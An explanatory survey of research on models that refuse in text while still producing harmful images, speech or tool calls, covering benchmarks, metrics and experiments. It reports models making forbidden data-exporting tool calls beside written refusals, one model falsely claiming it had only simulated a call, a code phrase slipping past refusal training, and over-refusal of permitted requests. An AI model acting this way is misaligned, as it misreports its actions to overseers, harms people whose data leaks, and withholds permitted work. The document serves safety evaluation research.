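# Harmful content in generated images, speech and video when the text output refuses

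## How a model can refuse in words and still produce harm

Many AI chat assistants now answer through several output channels, which include pictures, speech and video as well as text. Developers train the assistants to refuse harmful requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions or sexual images of a real person. The usual sign that this training has worked is a text refusal, a written statement by the model that it will not do what the user asked. But a text refusal provides evidence only about the text, not about a picture that comes with it. A separate program may have made the picture, or the same model may have made it in a mode that did not allow it to refuse. A channel mismatch occurs when one output channel refuses or is safe while another carries harmful content.

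Research in this area often mixes the question of how a model reacts to a harmful request made in speech or a picture with the question of whether the speech or pictures it produces are safe. Channel mismatch concerns the second question. He, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied the first in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models Should Take into Account ...*. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o model to refuse to judge anyone's emotions in a workplace, then asked it to make such judgments. It always refused when given transcripts, but refused 43.1% of the time when given 174 recordings. The failure was in how the model handled audio input. Because every answer was text, the experiment doesn't show whether the speech the model produces is safe.

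### Two ways to make a picture

In one arrangement, the chat model writes a description of the picture and sends it to a separate image generator, which sends back a file. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the chat model determines whether the conversation calls for an image, rewrites the user's wording into a "revised prompt", and calls one of the company's GPT Image models. The finished picture then appears as a separate item in the reply. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, describes a similar process in which the chat model writes the image prompt, returns the picture alongside its text, and can then edit that picture within the same request.

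The chat model's reply to the user and its request to the generator are separate outputs, and nothing forces them to be consistent. If the model refuses and sends no request, no image is produced. If it sends the request and then writes a refusal, the generator receives an ordinary request and will produce the image unless something else intervenes.

The other arrangement is a unified multimodal model, a single model that both understands and generates text and images. Language models write by predicting one token (a word or a fragment of one) after another. Janus-Pro, a unified model with openly available weights, makes images the same way, predicting a string of image tokens that a decoder converts into pixels. Harmon, another open model, builds up the image in repeated passes, filling in masked parts. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) experimented on both models in *Modal Aphasia*.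 They note that in Janus-Pro's standard image mode, the software starts the reply with a marker that opens an image, so the model begins generating the image before it can write a refusal.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, sent unsafe image requests to a group of open-source unified models, including Janus-Pro and Harmon, and counted no explicit refusals. They attribute this to generation pipelines that make refusal "structurally difficult". The result mostly reflects how the software is built, and is little evidence of what the models would have answered if they had been able to write text first.

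Commercial products are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as native to GPT-4o, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E generators. Yet it also describes a chat model that can decline to trigger the image generation process, and the developer documentation describes a call to a named image model. Both descriptions may be accurate. Aerni and colleagues note that ChatGPT's exact architecture is unknown, but they think text and images probably share an internal representation even if a sub-model generates the images. The narrower, practical question for a safety test is which component wrote the refusal and whether it also controlled the picture.

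### Two ways to speak

According to He and colleagues, voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and ChatGPT's first voice mode, began as chains in which one program transcribed the user's speech and the language model received only the transcript. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide describes the whole chain as speech recognition, then a text agent, then a program that reads the agent's text aloud. If the text is a refusal, the speech is too. Because the text is finished before any sound is produced, a developer can inspect it and hold back the speech until the system has an approved answer.

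An end-to-end speech model takes in or produces speech directly, without a separate transcription or read-aloud step. When it speaks, it generates both the words and the paralinguistic features of the voice, such as tone, emotion, accent and speaker identity. Some of these models also output text. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page, for example, lists both audio and text as outputs of that voice model. Because the text and speech are separate outputs, a check of the text alone does not cover the speech.

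GPT-Live 1 also mixes the two designs. It handles the conversation and passes harder work to a backend model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model did it. One spoken answer can combine a text model's content with a voice model's delivery, and training the text model to refuse does not determine how the voice model will sound.

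### Where a refusal can occur

The model can refuse a harmful request in text, a filter can block the request before generation starts, or another filter can block the finished output before the user receives it. OpenAI's addendum lists all three for GPT-4o's images. When either filter stops a request, it is a system-level block. The user gets an error message or nothing, and the model itself has not refused.

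A test that checks only the text will miscount these blocks. If a chat model writes that the picture is on its way and a filter then withholds it, the text looks like compliance, though no harm has reached anyone. Separating filter blocks from the model's own refusals also shows where the protection comes from. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *UniSAFE* that, on image tasks, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 produced system-level blocks but no refusals of their own. An open model run on a private computer has no such filter unless the user installs one. Without a filter, a model that also can't refuse in its image mode will produce any requested picture it is able to draw.

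Peng and colleagues sort responses to harmful requests into three classes, which are explicit refusals with safe content, harmless responses without a refusal, and unsafe responses. Janus-Pro refused none of the unsafe image requests, yet 66% of its responses to them were classed as safe. A response can be harmless because training steered the model away from the dangerous part of the request, because the model misunderstood the request, or because it draws badly. The classification does not distinguish these causes, and only the first is a safeguard that one would expect to survive in a more capable model.

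An output filter can examine a whole picture before releasing it, but live speech reaches the listener while the model is still producing it. OpenAI's system for GPT-Live checks inputs and outputs as the conversation unfolds. It can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text, or end the call, but the listener may already have heard part of the answer. For video, OpenAI runs safety models on the frames from its Sora 2 generator and on a transcript of the audio. The transcript preserves the words but loses most of the delivery.

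### Three forms of the failure

"The model refused, but the output was harmful" can describe three different events, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In a same-reply mismatch, one reply contains both a refusal and harmful output. For example, a user asks for a violent picture of a real person and receives the picture along with a paragraph declining to make it. The best-defined similar case comes from AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a model that answered a request for protected medical data by saying it had to follow data protection protocols, while it issued the calls to fetch and export the data. An order to an image generator is also a tool call, so the same mismatch could in principle occur with pictures, although the paper's experiments involved none. Cartagena and Teixeira score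 the text of the final message, after all tool calls have ended, so some of the refusals they count came after the forbidden act. An automated test that saves only the text will record a same-reply mismatch as a successful refusal, although a user who looks at the whole reply can spot it at once.

In a cross-request mismatch, a model refuses a request for text but fulfils the same request when the user asks for an image or speech. Neither reply contradicts itself, so the mismatch is visible only when the two are compared. A matched-request test looks for it by putting the same request to a model twice and changing only the output channel. Matching the requests is difficult because a picture of a bomb and written instructions for building one are different harms, even if both requests mention a bomb. *UniSAFE* holds the intended harm constant across several kinds of image request, but it draws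 its image and text requests from separate lists of harms, so a gap between its image and text results reflects the subject matter as well as the channel.

In a harmless-text mismatch, the text neither refuses nor contains anything objectionable, and the harm is only in the image, speech or video. The simplest case is a harmful picture under the line "Here is your image". (If the model would have refused the same request as text, the case is also a cross-request mismatch, but you can't tell that from the picture alone.) An image can also hold a complete written answer, which a filter that reads only the text channel would miss. OpenAI's addendum lists the ability to render text and instructional diagrams as a new source of risk and gives weapon schematics as the example. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, testers adapted biology and cybersecurity questions from tests of language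 models, had the image model write its working and answer inside a picture, and graded the answer.

Tone can also make speech harmful when the words are not. For the speech dataset *Beyond Content* (2026), researchers had a language model write sentences that hint at horror, sarcasm or sexual tension, and then had a speech synthesizer perform them with emotion. The transcripts contain no explicit or harmful language by design. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) lists tone, pitch, volume and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) as cues that can make words seem more toxic or make the intent behind them plainer. Even a chained voice system can produce this kind of harm, because the read-aloud program sets the delivery of whatever text it receives.

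### Measures, with a worked example

The basic measure is the unsafe output rate, the share of test requests that end in harmful output, which many papers call the attack success rate. Large tests usually rely on a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's output, to decide what counts as harmful. Its verdict depends on the information it is given. Peng and colleagues grade every output twice, once on its own and once with a summary of what the user wanted. An instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire looks harmless on its own, but not if the summary shows that the equipment is high-voltage. A gory picture can count as harmful on its own, even if the request was innocent.

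Refusals also need a definition. Cartagena and Teixeira detect them by matching phrases at three levels of strictness, because a hedged, partial refusal can be counted as a refusal or not.

A model can easily achieve a low unsafe output rate by refusing everything, so careful tests also measure over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the rules allow. For example, Peng and colleagues judged Chameleon, an open unified model, safe on more than 98% of harmful requests in each of their four tasks involving questions about images, but its usefulness score of 0.245 was the lowest of any model on those tasks. Measuring over-refusal requires a second set of requests that are all permissible.

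The conditional mismatch rate is the share of replies with a text refusal that also contain harmful output in another channel. It equals N(text refusal and harmful output) / N(text refusal), where N counts replies. Neither of the previous two measures describes this mismatch within a single reply.

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to an assistant that can reply with text and an image together, and saves both parts of every reply.

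| | Harmful image | No harmful image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text refuses | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Text does not refuse | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The "no harmful image" column covers replies with a harmless picture, no picture, or a picture that a filter withheld. In a text-only test, this assistant has an 80% refusal rate. The unsafe output rate for images is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. The conditional mismatch rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%. The same 40 replies make up 4% of all requests, so it helps to check which of the two rates a paper reports. The table gives no over-refusal rate because all the requests were harmful.

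In this example, a harmful image accompanies 5% of the replies that refuse and 50% of those that do not, so a refusal goes with one-tenth the risk. Someone relying on the text-only test would look for harmful images only among the 200 replies without a refusal. They would miss 40 of the 140 harmful images, or 29%, which accompany replies that the test counted as successes.

Suppose the tester had kept only the two totals, 800 refusals and 140 harmful images. All 140 images might have come with refusals, or all might have come with the 200 other replies. The conditional mismatch rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 17.5%, and the totals alone can't narrow that range. Cartagena and Teixeira make this point about agent tests that score refusal and harm separately, but their example is poor. They imagine a model with a 60% refusal rate and an 80% harm completion rate, and say the overlap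 could be close to zero. If both figures are shares of the same runs, at least 40% of the runs must contain both refusal and harm.

The text and image being compared have to come from the same reply, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same request. Suppose a model has even odds, on every request, of either refusing and drawing nothing or complying and drawing something harmful. It never refuses and draws a harmful image in the same reply. But if a tester pairs the text from one run with the image from another, a quarter of the pairs will show a refusal beside a harmful image. The conditional mismatch rate, which is the share of refusals accompanied by a harmful image, will then come out at 50% when the true figure is zero.

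A conditional mismatch rate of zero also doesn't show that a model is safe. Cartagena and Teixeira warn that their own measure is 0% for a model that never refuses. The conditional rate is undefined for such a model because there are no refusals to divide by. For example, Janus-Pro refused none of the unsafe image requests in Peng and colleagues' test, so it has no conditional mismatch rate for images, but the judge model still rated about a fifth of its responses unsafe in light of the request.

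## Controlled experiments on whether a text refusal reaches the image or the action

Developers mostly train models to refuse in text. One explanation for channel mismatch is that this training only partly carries over to images and actions. In the closest test of this with images, researchers trained a unified multimodal model to refuse in text and then checked what it would still draw. Other researchers gave language models tools and compared the models' text with their tool calls.

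### Drawing what a model cannot describe

A model can refuse to generate a picture because of its content only if the part that writes the refusal has some information about what the picture will show. Aerni and colleagues found that this information is often missing. They call it modal aphasia when a model has memorised how something looks and can draw it but cannot describe it in writing.

In their first test, the researchers used nine famous film posters. In August 2025 they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw each poster from memory and, in a separate conversation, to describe it accurately. A judge model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, compared both with the original, merged its observations into one checklist per poster, and graded the drawing and the description against it. The researchers ran the grading three times and corrected the checklists by hand. The drawings failed about 6%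 of the items and the descriptions about 45%. For the second Harry Potter film, ChatGPT drew the poster almost correctly, but its description added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, who are not on it.

The checklist is somewhat unfair to the descriptions. It includes items such as "Malfoy is not present", which the judge model wrote after spotting invented details in ChatGPT's answers. The descriptions contained nearly all of these inventions, so they were bound to fail those items. But the gap remains when those items are excluded. In the one grading run for which Aerni and colleagues print the counts, the descriptions got 43 of the other 122 items wrong (35%) and the drawings got 6 wrong (5%).

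The poster result also comes only from ChatGPT. The researchers left out Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and xAI's Grok 3 and 4 because those models could not reproduce the posters at all, and they chose posters that ChatGPT was likely to have memorised. In a later run, they told ChatGPT to visualise each poster before describing it, but this did not eliminate the gap.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often ChatGPT's training data included images of a poster and how often it included descriptions. To control the training material, Aerni and colleagues made 600 portraits of fictional people, gave each a random name, and trained the open models Janus-Pro and Harmon to draw the right face for each name. They changed only the language-model part of each system, so the new knowledge had to be stored there. Both models then drew faces with mostly correct eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories.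 On multiple-choice questions about the same features, they scored little better than the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

A second dataset used invented words for colours, patterns, shapes and positions. The models trained on 80% of the 840 possible combinations and could also draw the combinations they had not seen, so they had learned what each word looked like and had not just memorised whole pictures. They still did badly when asked which ordinary word each invented word stood for. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97% of its images, yet chose the correct corner in words less often than the 25% expected from guessing. (Harmon's results deserve less weight, because it is poor at text tasks in general and the researchers discarded answers they could not interpret.)

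This result is less surprising given that the training always went from a word to a picture and never from the word to a description. Aerni and colleagues compare it to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" struggles to answer that B is A. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers diagnose AI image models with aphasia-like disorder, develop self-healing framework* describes a split in the other direction, in which models correctly read the layout of a beach scene and then draw it flipped. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* (2026) suggests a possible cause, that a model's internal representations of images and language do not line up, but it concerns models that read images rather than generate them.

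### Refusal training with a harmless stand-in

For their safety case study, Aerni and colleagues used feet as a harmless stand-in for something a developer wants to ban. They first trained Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten Google results. The phrase represents a code word that circulates on a forum but is unknown to the developer.

They then taught the model to answer 110 requests for pictures of feet with a fixed refusal sentence, and 110 ordinary image requests with a line of agreement followed by the marker that opens an image. The requests for feet included deliberate misspellings but never the code phrase. They could not run this experiment on Harmon because its image mode always produces an image and so cannot refuse.

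The trained models refused 89% of requests that named feet and 24% of those that used the code phrase. They never refused a request for an ordinary object. When the researchers forced the models to draw by supplying the opening marker themselves, the models still produced recognisable feet.

The 24% refusal rate is an average over three training runs. Two of the models never refused the code phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. The researchers used only two wordings for each condition and sampled each one 512 times, so the percentages are precise for those wordings but are weak evidence about others.

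Aerni and colleagues conclude that the refusal applies mainly in text, while the concept stays accessible in images. The drop from 89% to 24% cannot establish this, because both figures come from requests for an image. The experiment changed the wording of the request and kept the output channel the same, whereas a matched-request test would keep the wording and change the channel. A text-only model trained to refuse questions about feet might also answer a question about secondary balance units, because nobody had trained it to refuse that phrase.

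The argument for the image channel depends on the earlier experiments. Janus-Pro learned the code phrase by drawing, and the tests with faces and shapes suggest that it can't describe in words most of what it learns that way. If the model uses text to decide whether to refuse before it starts the picture, it may have no information connecting the phrase to feet. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not ask these models what the phrase meant or whether they would refuse to write about it.

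An experiment could separate the two explanations by teaching the phrase to some models through written definitions and to others through pictures, then giving them all the same refusal training. If only the models taught through pictures failed to refuse, the problem would be the link between pictures and words. If both groups failed equally, the models would simply have failed to generalise to an unseen synonym. Asking the models for both text and images would show whether the output channel matters on its own. The experiment would also need an unfamiliar phrase for something permissible, because the model that refused 72% of the time may have learned to refuse odd phrases without learning that this one meant feet. Without these controls, it is unclear how much of the 65-point gap, if any, is due to the image channel.

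It is better established, though less surprising, that the models can still draw feet. The refusal training covered only the text of the reply and the marker that opens an image, so it taught the model when to start drawing and did not directly target its ability to draw feet. In a commercial product where people can only type requests, that ability matters when the refusal fails for another reason, such as a synonym the developers did not foresee. With an open model, anyone who runs the software can supply the marker, as Janus-Pro's standard image mode does.

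### Refusals written beside a tool call

Some assistants request images through a tool call, so experiments on tool calls can suggest whether a written refusal stops the request. Three 2026 studies tested whether tool calls still happen when the text refuses, but none of their tools generated images. Cartagena and Teixeira used mock tools for data such as patient records, client accounts, legal files and server passwords. Gupta, Saha and colleagues, in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used similar tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, in *Before Retrieval Begins*, used one tool that fetches a web page.

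The rates in these studies poorly predict how often an assistant would request a harmful picture, because calling an image generator is usually harmless and the harm depends on the picture description that the model sends. In four of Cartagena and Teixeira's six subject areas, by contrast, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, because the tool's description states that it returns such data.

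Cartagena and Teixeira recorded the text and the tool calls of the same interaction, which makes theirs a test for same-reply mismatches. They tested six commercial and open models in February 2026 and collected 17,420 usable runs, including harmless control requests. They sort each run into one of four outcomes:

- The model makes no forbidden call.
- The model makes a forbidden call and refuses in its text, which they call GAP.
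- The model makes a forbidden call and its text repeats personal data planted in the tool's results, which they call LEAK.
- The model makes a forbidden call with neither a refusal nor leaked data in the text.

A reply that refuses but also repeats the data counts as LEAK, so GAP covers only replies whose text looks safe.

GAP stayed below 10% of all runs with harmful requests in five of the models and reached 28% in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The conditional mismatch rate, here the share of these safe-looking refusals that came with a forbidden call, was much higher and depended heavily on the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, the rate was 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals), 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four. With a system prompt that told the model to check authorisation before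 any call, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

The 79.3% figure partly reflects the instructions. The prompt that encouraged tool use told the model to call the relevant tools before responding, so a model that queried the data as instructed and then declined to share it would count as a mismatch. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the query is itself the violation, because in a real system it reaches the data source immediately. The equivalent for images would be an assistant that generates a forbidden image and then declines to provide it. Whether this harms anyone depends on whether the product has already put the file in the reply.

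Even with the safety prompt, 219 GAP cases remained across the six models, and 167 of them involved exactly one forbidden call. Nearly half of the 219 came from legal requests. Words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" tended to trigger text refusals without stopping the forbidden call.

Nawal and colleagues avoid much of the timing problem. They gave seven open models a web address with a harmful request and examined the text that each model wrote in the same turn as its call. The model wrote this text before the page came back, so a refusal in it cannot have been a reaction to the page. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls. The share ranged from 11.5% in Llama-3.1-8B to 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo-12B, apart from Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls and wrote no refusal with any of them. The 33.6% is not comparable with the 79.3%, because it is a share of calls and the 79.3%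 is a share of refusals.

Fetching a page does little harm in itself, so Nawal and colleagues also had a judge model grade the final answers. On average, 74.5% of the answers that followed a call were harmful. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 8% of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory to another 59.5%. Grading only the answers that followed a call would have missed those.

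### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues looked for cross-request mismatches. They tested five open models, each on 384 matched sets of requests. Each set put a harmful request to the model in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools and a more urgent prompt. Their main measure is how many of the requests a model refused in chat led to a forbidden call once it had tools. The table gives the results without the more urgent prompt. The last column is calculated from their published totals.

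| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call after a chat refusal | Forbidden call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models were less likely to make a forbidden call when they had refused the request in chat. The chance was about half as high for Llama, while the chat refusal made little difference for Qwen. Some of the reduction may not come from refusals carrying over, because the most blatant requests are probably the easiest to refuse in any setting.

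Command R's rates are low mostly because it tends not to call tools. It called a tool for 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. It called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Like the feet experiment, this comparison changes two things at once. The versions with tools also name a specific tool and ask the model to use it, while the chat versions mention no tools. Gupta and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the gap to the tools alone. Cartagena and Teixeira's results suggest that naming the tool is not the main cause. They ran their requests with and without the tool's name, and the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2, at 10 percentage points.

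With safety instructions in the system prompt, forbidden calls after a chat refusal fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama and from 63% to 39% in Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral. Prompts that pressed the model harder raised the rate in Qwen and Mistral but not in the other three models, so the gap between refusal and action does not depend on such pressure.

Gupta and colleagues also give two examples in which Gemma refused in text but made the forbidden tool call in the same reply. In one, the model refused to open a privileged legal file, then offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool if it had a valid reason. It wrote that it had "only simulated the tool call", but the log shows a real call with the setting for privileged files switched on. An assistant with an image tool could make the same mistake if it tried to show what a forbidden request would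 look like.

### How much of a refusal carries over

Cartagena and Teixeira propose a "dual pathway hypothesis" to explain these gaps. Safety training mainly rewards good text, and they suggest that a model chooses its tool calls through a partly separate process that this training affects less. Part of their evidence is that GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced social security numbers and passwords with "[REDACTED]" in its text while passing the real values to a tool.

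The two processes can't be fully separate, because written safety instructions changed the calls as well as the text. With the safety prompt, the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%, and all five other models improved too. But the models improved mainly by using tools less. GPT-5.2 made no call at all in 22% of runs with the neutral prompt and 67% with the safety prompt. In the runs where it did call a tool, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%. (Where any call to a data tool counts as forbidden, a model has little room to act safely except by not calling.)

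The models in Nawal and colleagues' study also fetched pages less often for harmful requests when they had no safety prompt. They fetched the page 95% to 100% of the time when asked only to summarise it, but 8% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, when a request with the same address asked for help with something harmful. The researchers then replaced parts of the harmful requests with neutral wording. Neutralising the requested action, such as explaining how to produce a drug, changed the fetch rate by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for neutralising the harmful topic. The replacements also changed how natural and specific the requests sounded, so the 19-point change can't be attributed entirely to the harmfulness of the action.

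Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a "refusal direction". A new prompt's refusal signal is how far its numbers lie along this direction.

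If chat refusals fail to carry over because this signal is weaker when tools are present, the signal should drop when the model has tools, a low signal should predict a forbidden call, and restoring the signal should prevent the call. The signal dropped in four of the five models, with Llama as the exception. It predicted forbidden calls in all five, with scores from 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

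The third mostly failed. Resetting the signal to its level in the matching chat request removed only 13% to 34% of forbidden calls in four of the models. It removed 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had originally made forbidden calls on just 13% of the prompts. Most of the removed calls disappeared because the model stopped calling tools, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were still forbidden. In Mistral and Llama, pushing the signal high enough to remove nearly all forbidden calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests, a form of over-refusal.

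It is also doubtful whether the direction represents refusal in every model. If it did, removing it should make each model refuse less, as it did in Command R, Mistral and Llama. But removing it raised the refusal rate in Gemma and in Qwen (from 78% to 94%). This makes the internal evidence weakest for Qwen, the model with the largest gap between chat and tools.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found more sharing between channels when they studied model inputs. They used refusal directions taken from text to make five multimodal models safer, including against harmful requests in video, without any multimodal safety data. This suggests that a model can recognise harm in similar ways across different kinds of input, but it does not show that a refusal also applies to images the model generates.

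Nawal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether text refusal carries over to tool calls. They trained seven models, each on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers, and then measured the models' tool calls. The training data contained no tools, and its harmful requests were different from those in the test. Calls on harmful requests fell most in Mistral-Nemo-12B (by 61.5 percentage points), Hermes-3 (54.8) and Llama-3.1-8B (19.6). These three models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so the training had not simply broken their use of the tool.

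The researchers also measured how each model's calls changed when they pushed its internal numbers along a refusal direction taken from text. Calls fell by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the same three models in the same order as before, which suggests that written refusal and the decision to call are more closely linked in some models than in others. Three models are too few to be confident of the pattern, and in Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of push increased calls by 11.9 points.

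The training did not clearly succeed in the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer calls on harmful requests, but its calls on harmless ones fell to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once and used the same settings for all seven, so different settings might have worked better. The three successful models also still made some harmful calls. Refusal training in text can therefore reduce harmful actions, but a developer would have to check each model's tool calls to see how well it had worked.

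## Comparisons of text and image output

If refusal training only partly extends to images, models should produce harmful images more often than harmful text. In *UniSAFE*, a benchmark from March 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this on 15 models, two of them commercial. They conclude that nearly all the models are less safe when the output is an image. The evidence is good for GPT-5, but for Gemini 2.5 and the open models, the size and sometimes the direction of the gap depend on the task, the grader and the choice of requests.

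### How UniSAFE turns a harm into test items

*UniSAFE* has seven tasks. Four of them end in an image:

- Text to image: the model draws a scene from a written description.
- Image editing: the model changes a picture that the user supplies.
- Image composition: the model merges two supplied pictures.
- Multi-turn editing: the model draws a picture and then edits it in three further steps.

In the other three, the model responds in text to a written request, a request written inside a picture, or a written question about a picture.

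To make the test items, the researchers first collected 20 "unsafe triggers" for each kind of harm. A trigger is the smallest element that makes a request break the rules, such as "knife attack". Gemini 2.5 Pro then expanded the triggers into fuller targets. For images, the knife attack becomes a kitchen scene in which one person threatens another with a knife. Gemini also wrote a version of each target for every task in its group, and a Gemini image model drew the pictures that some tasks need as input. Two human experts checked each set of items, and a third settled disagreements. The result was 781 image targets for four tasks and 1,226 text targets for three, or 6,802 items in all. (An appendix lists 862 image targets, which would make 7,126 items.)

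Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged the outputs. A refusal scored 0, a harmless output 1, a moderately risky output 2 and a highly risky one 3. Scores of 2 and 3 counted towards the unsafe output rate. The researchers averaged this rate across categories of harm, weighting each equally, and then across the three judges.

### Unsafe output rates

Five models have results for all seven tasks. The table gives their unsafe output rates in per cent, with the image tasks first.

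| Model | Text to image | Image editing | Composition | Multi-turn editing | Text to text | Writing in a picture to text | Question about a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
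| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 43.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 both did worse on every image task than on any text task. GPT-5's rates were 5.5% to 12.7% for text and 26.4% to 34.8% for images. Gemini's were higher throughout, at 26.5% to 36.4% and 43.5% to 53.9%. (The appendix gives GPT-5's average for image tasks as 32.97%, but the published rates average 30.4%. The figure of 32.97% is Gemini's average for text tasks.)

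The simplest comparison is between text-to-image and text-to-text, because neither requires the model to understand a picture. Twelve models can do both, and 11 of them had a higher rate for images. The exception was Nexus-GEN, whose rate was half a point higher for text. The median gap was 12.5 points. The open model Show-o had by far the largest gap, with 60.6% for images and 15.5% for text. It is built on a small, older language model, so it may have been too weak to write the harmful text.

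The pattern does not hold for the harder image tasks. Nexus-GEN and OmniGen2 produced harmful output in 19.4% and 17.4% of multi-turn edits, less than half their rates for text-to-text tasks. On average across all seven tasks, Nexus-GEN, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1 did worse on text than on images, though in some cases only slightly. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often fail to understand complex image instructions and produce arbitrary output, which tends to be harmless.

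### How much of the gap comes from the output channel

*UniSAFE* does not compare text with images on matched requests, because its text and image tasks have separate targets and cover different harms. Every category has equal weight, so misuse of copyrighted characters or a person's likeness, which counts only for images, makes up a seventh of the image score. Cybersecurity, privacy and scams, which count only for text, make up a third of the text score.

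Even a category that appears in both groups can have different standards. A picture of someone brandishing a weapon counts as harmful even if it isn't graphic, while the nearest text category covers making or passing on threats. A still from an ordinary thriller could therefore count as harmful even if a page from the same thriller would not. Lee and colleagues found models especially weak on this kind of violence in images, and developers may have chosen to allow some of those images.

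Most image targets describe the scene outright, while the text requests present the harm as part of an ordinary task, such as summarising or translating. It's hard to say whether this widens or narrows the gap between text and image output. For Gemini, the comparison also involves two different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images.

The grading is another problem. The researchers report a correlation of 0.962 between the judge models' ratings and those of human raters, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They calculated it from 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, rather than from individual outputs. The human averages range from 0.54 to 2.14, largely because the models differ so much. Such a correlation can be very high even if the judges are consistently too lenient on text.

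The published averages suggest that they were. The next table, calculated from those averages, gives the average risk rating (from 0 to 3) for image tasks minus the average for text tasks. "Qwen" again refers to two models, Qwen-Image for pictures and Qwen2.5-VL for text.

| Model | Gap according to human raters | Gap according to judge models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
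| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The human raters found a gap in risk between text and images for GPT-5, hardly any for Gemini and none for Qwen. On the two simplest tasks, they rated Gemini's text as riskier than its images (1.69 against 1.42). Some of GPT-5's remaining gap could come from the scale, which scores a refusal lower than a harmless answer.

Gemini's result also depends on the judge. Its rate for text to image was 22.8 points higher than for text to text with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 3.4 points higher with Qwen, and 3.4 points lower with GPT-5 nano. Gemini 2.5 Pro was grading its own text in this comparison, although it graded other models' text leniently too. GPT-5's gap varies much less, from 16 to 25 points across the three judges.

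In an independent benchmark, some open models produced unsafe text more often than unsafe images. Peng and colleagues judged 34% of Janus-Pro's text answers and 20% of its images unsafe in light of the request, whereas Lee and colleagues found 50% for text and 64% for images from the same model. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Emu3 and JanusFlow each gave unsafe text about 81% of the time and unsafe images about 15% of the time, while the small model Tar-1.5B was slightly worse on images than on text. Their text and image requests are not matched either. All four models scored below 0.37 on a separate test of drawing complex scenes, so many of their images may have been safe only because they were poorly drawn.

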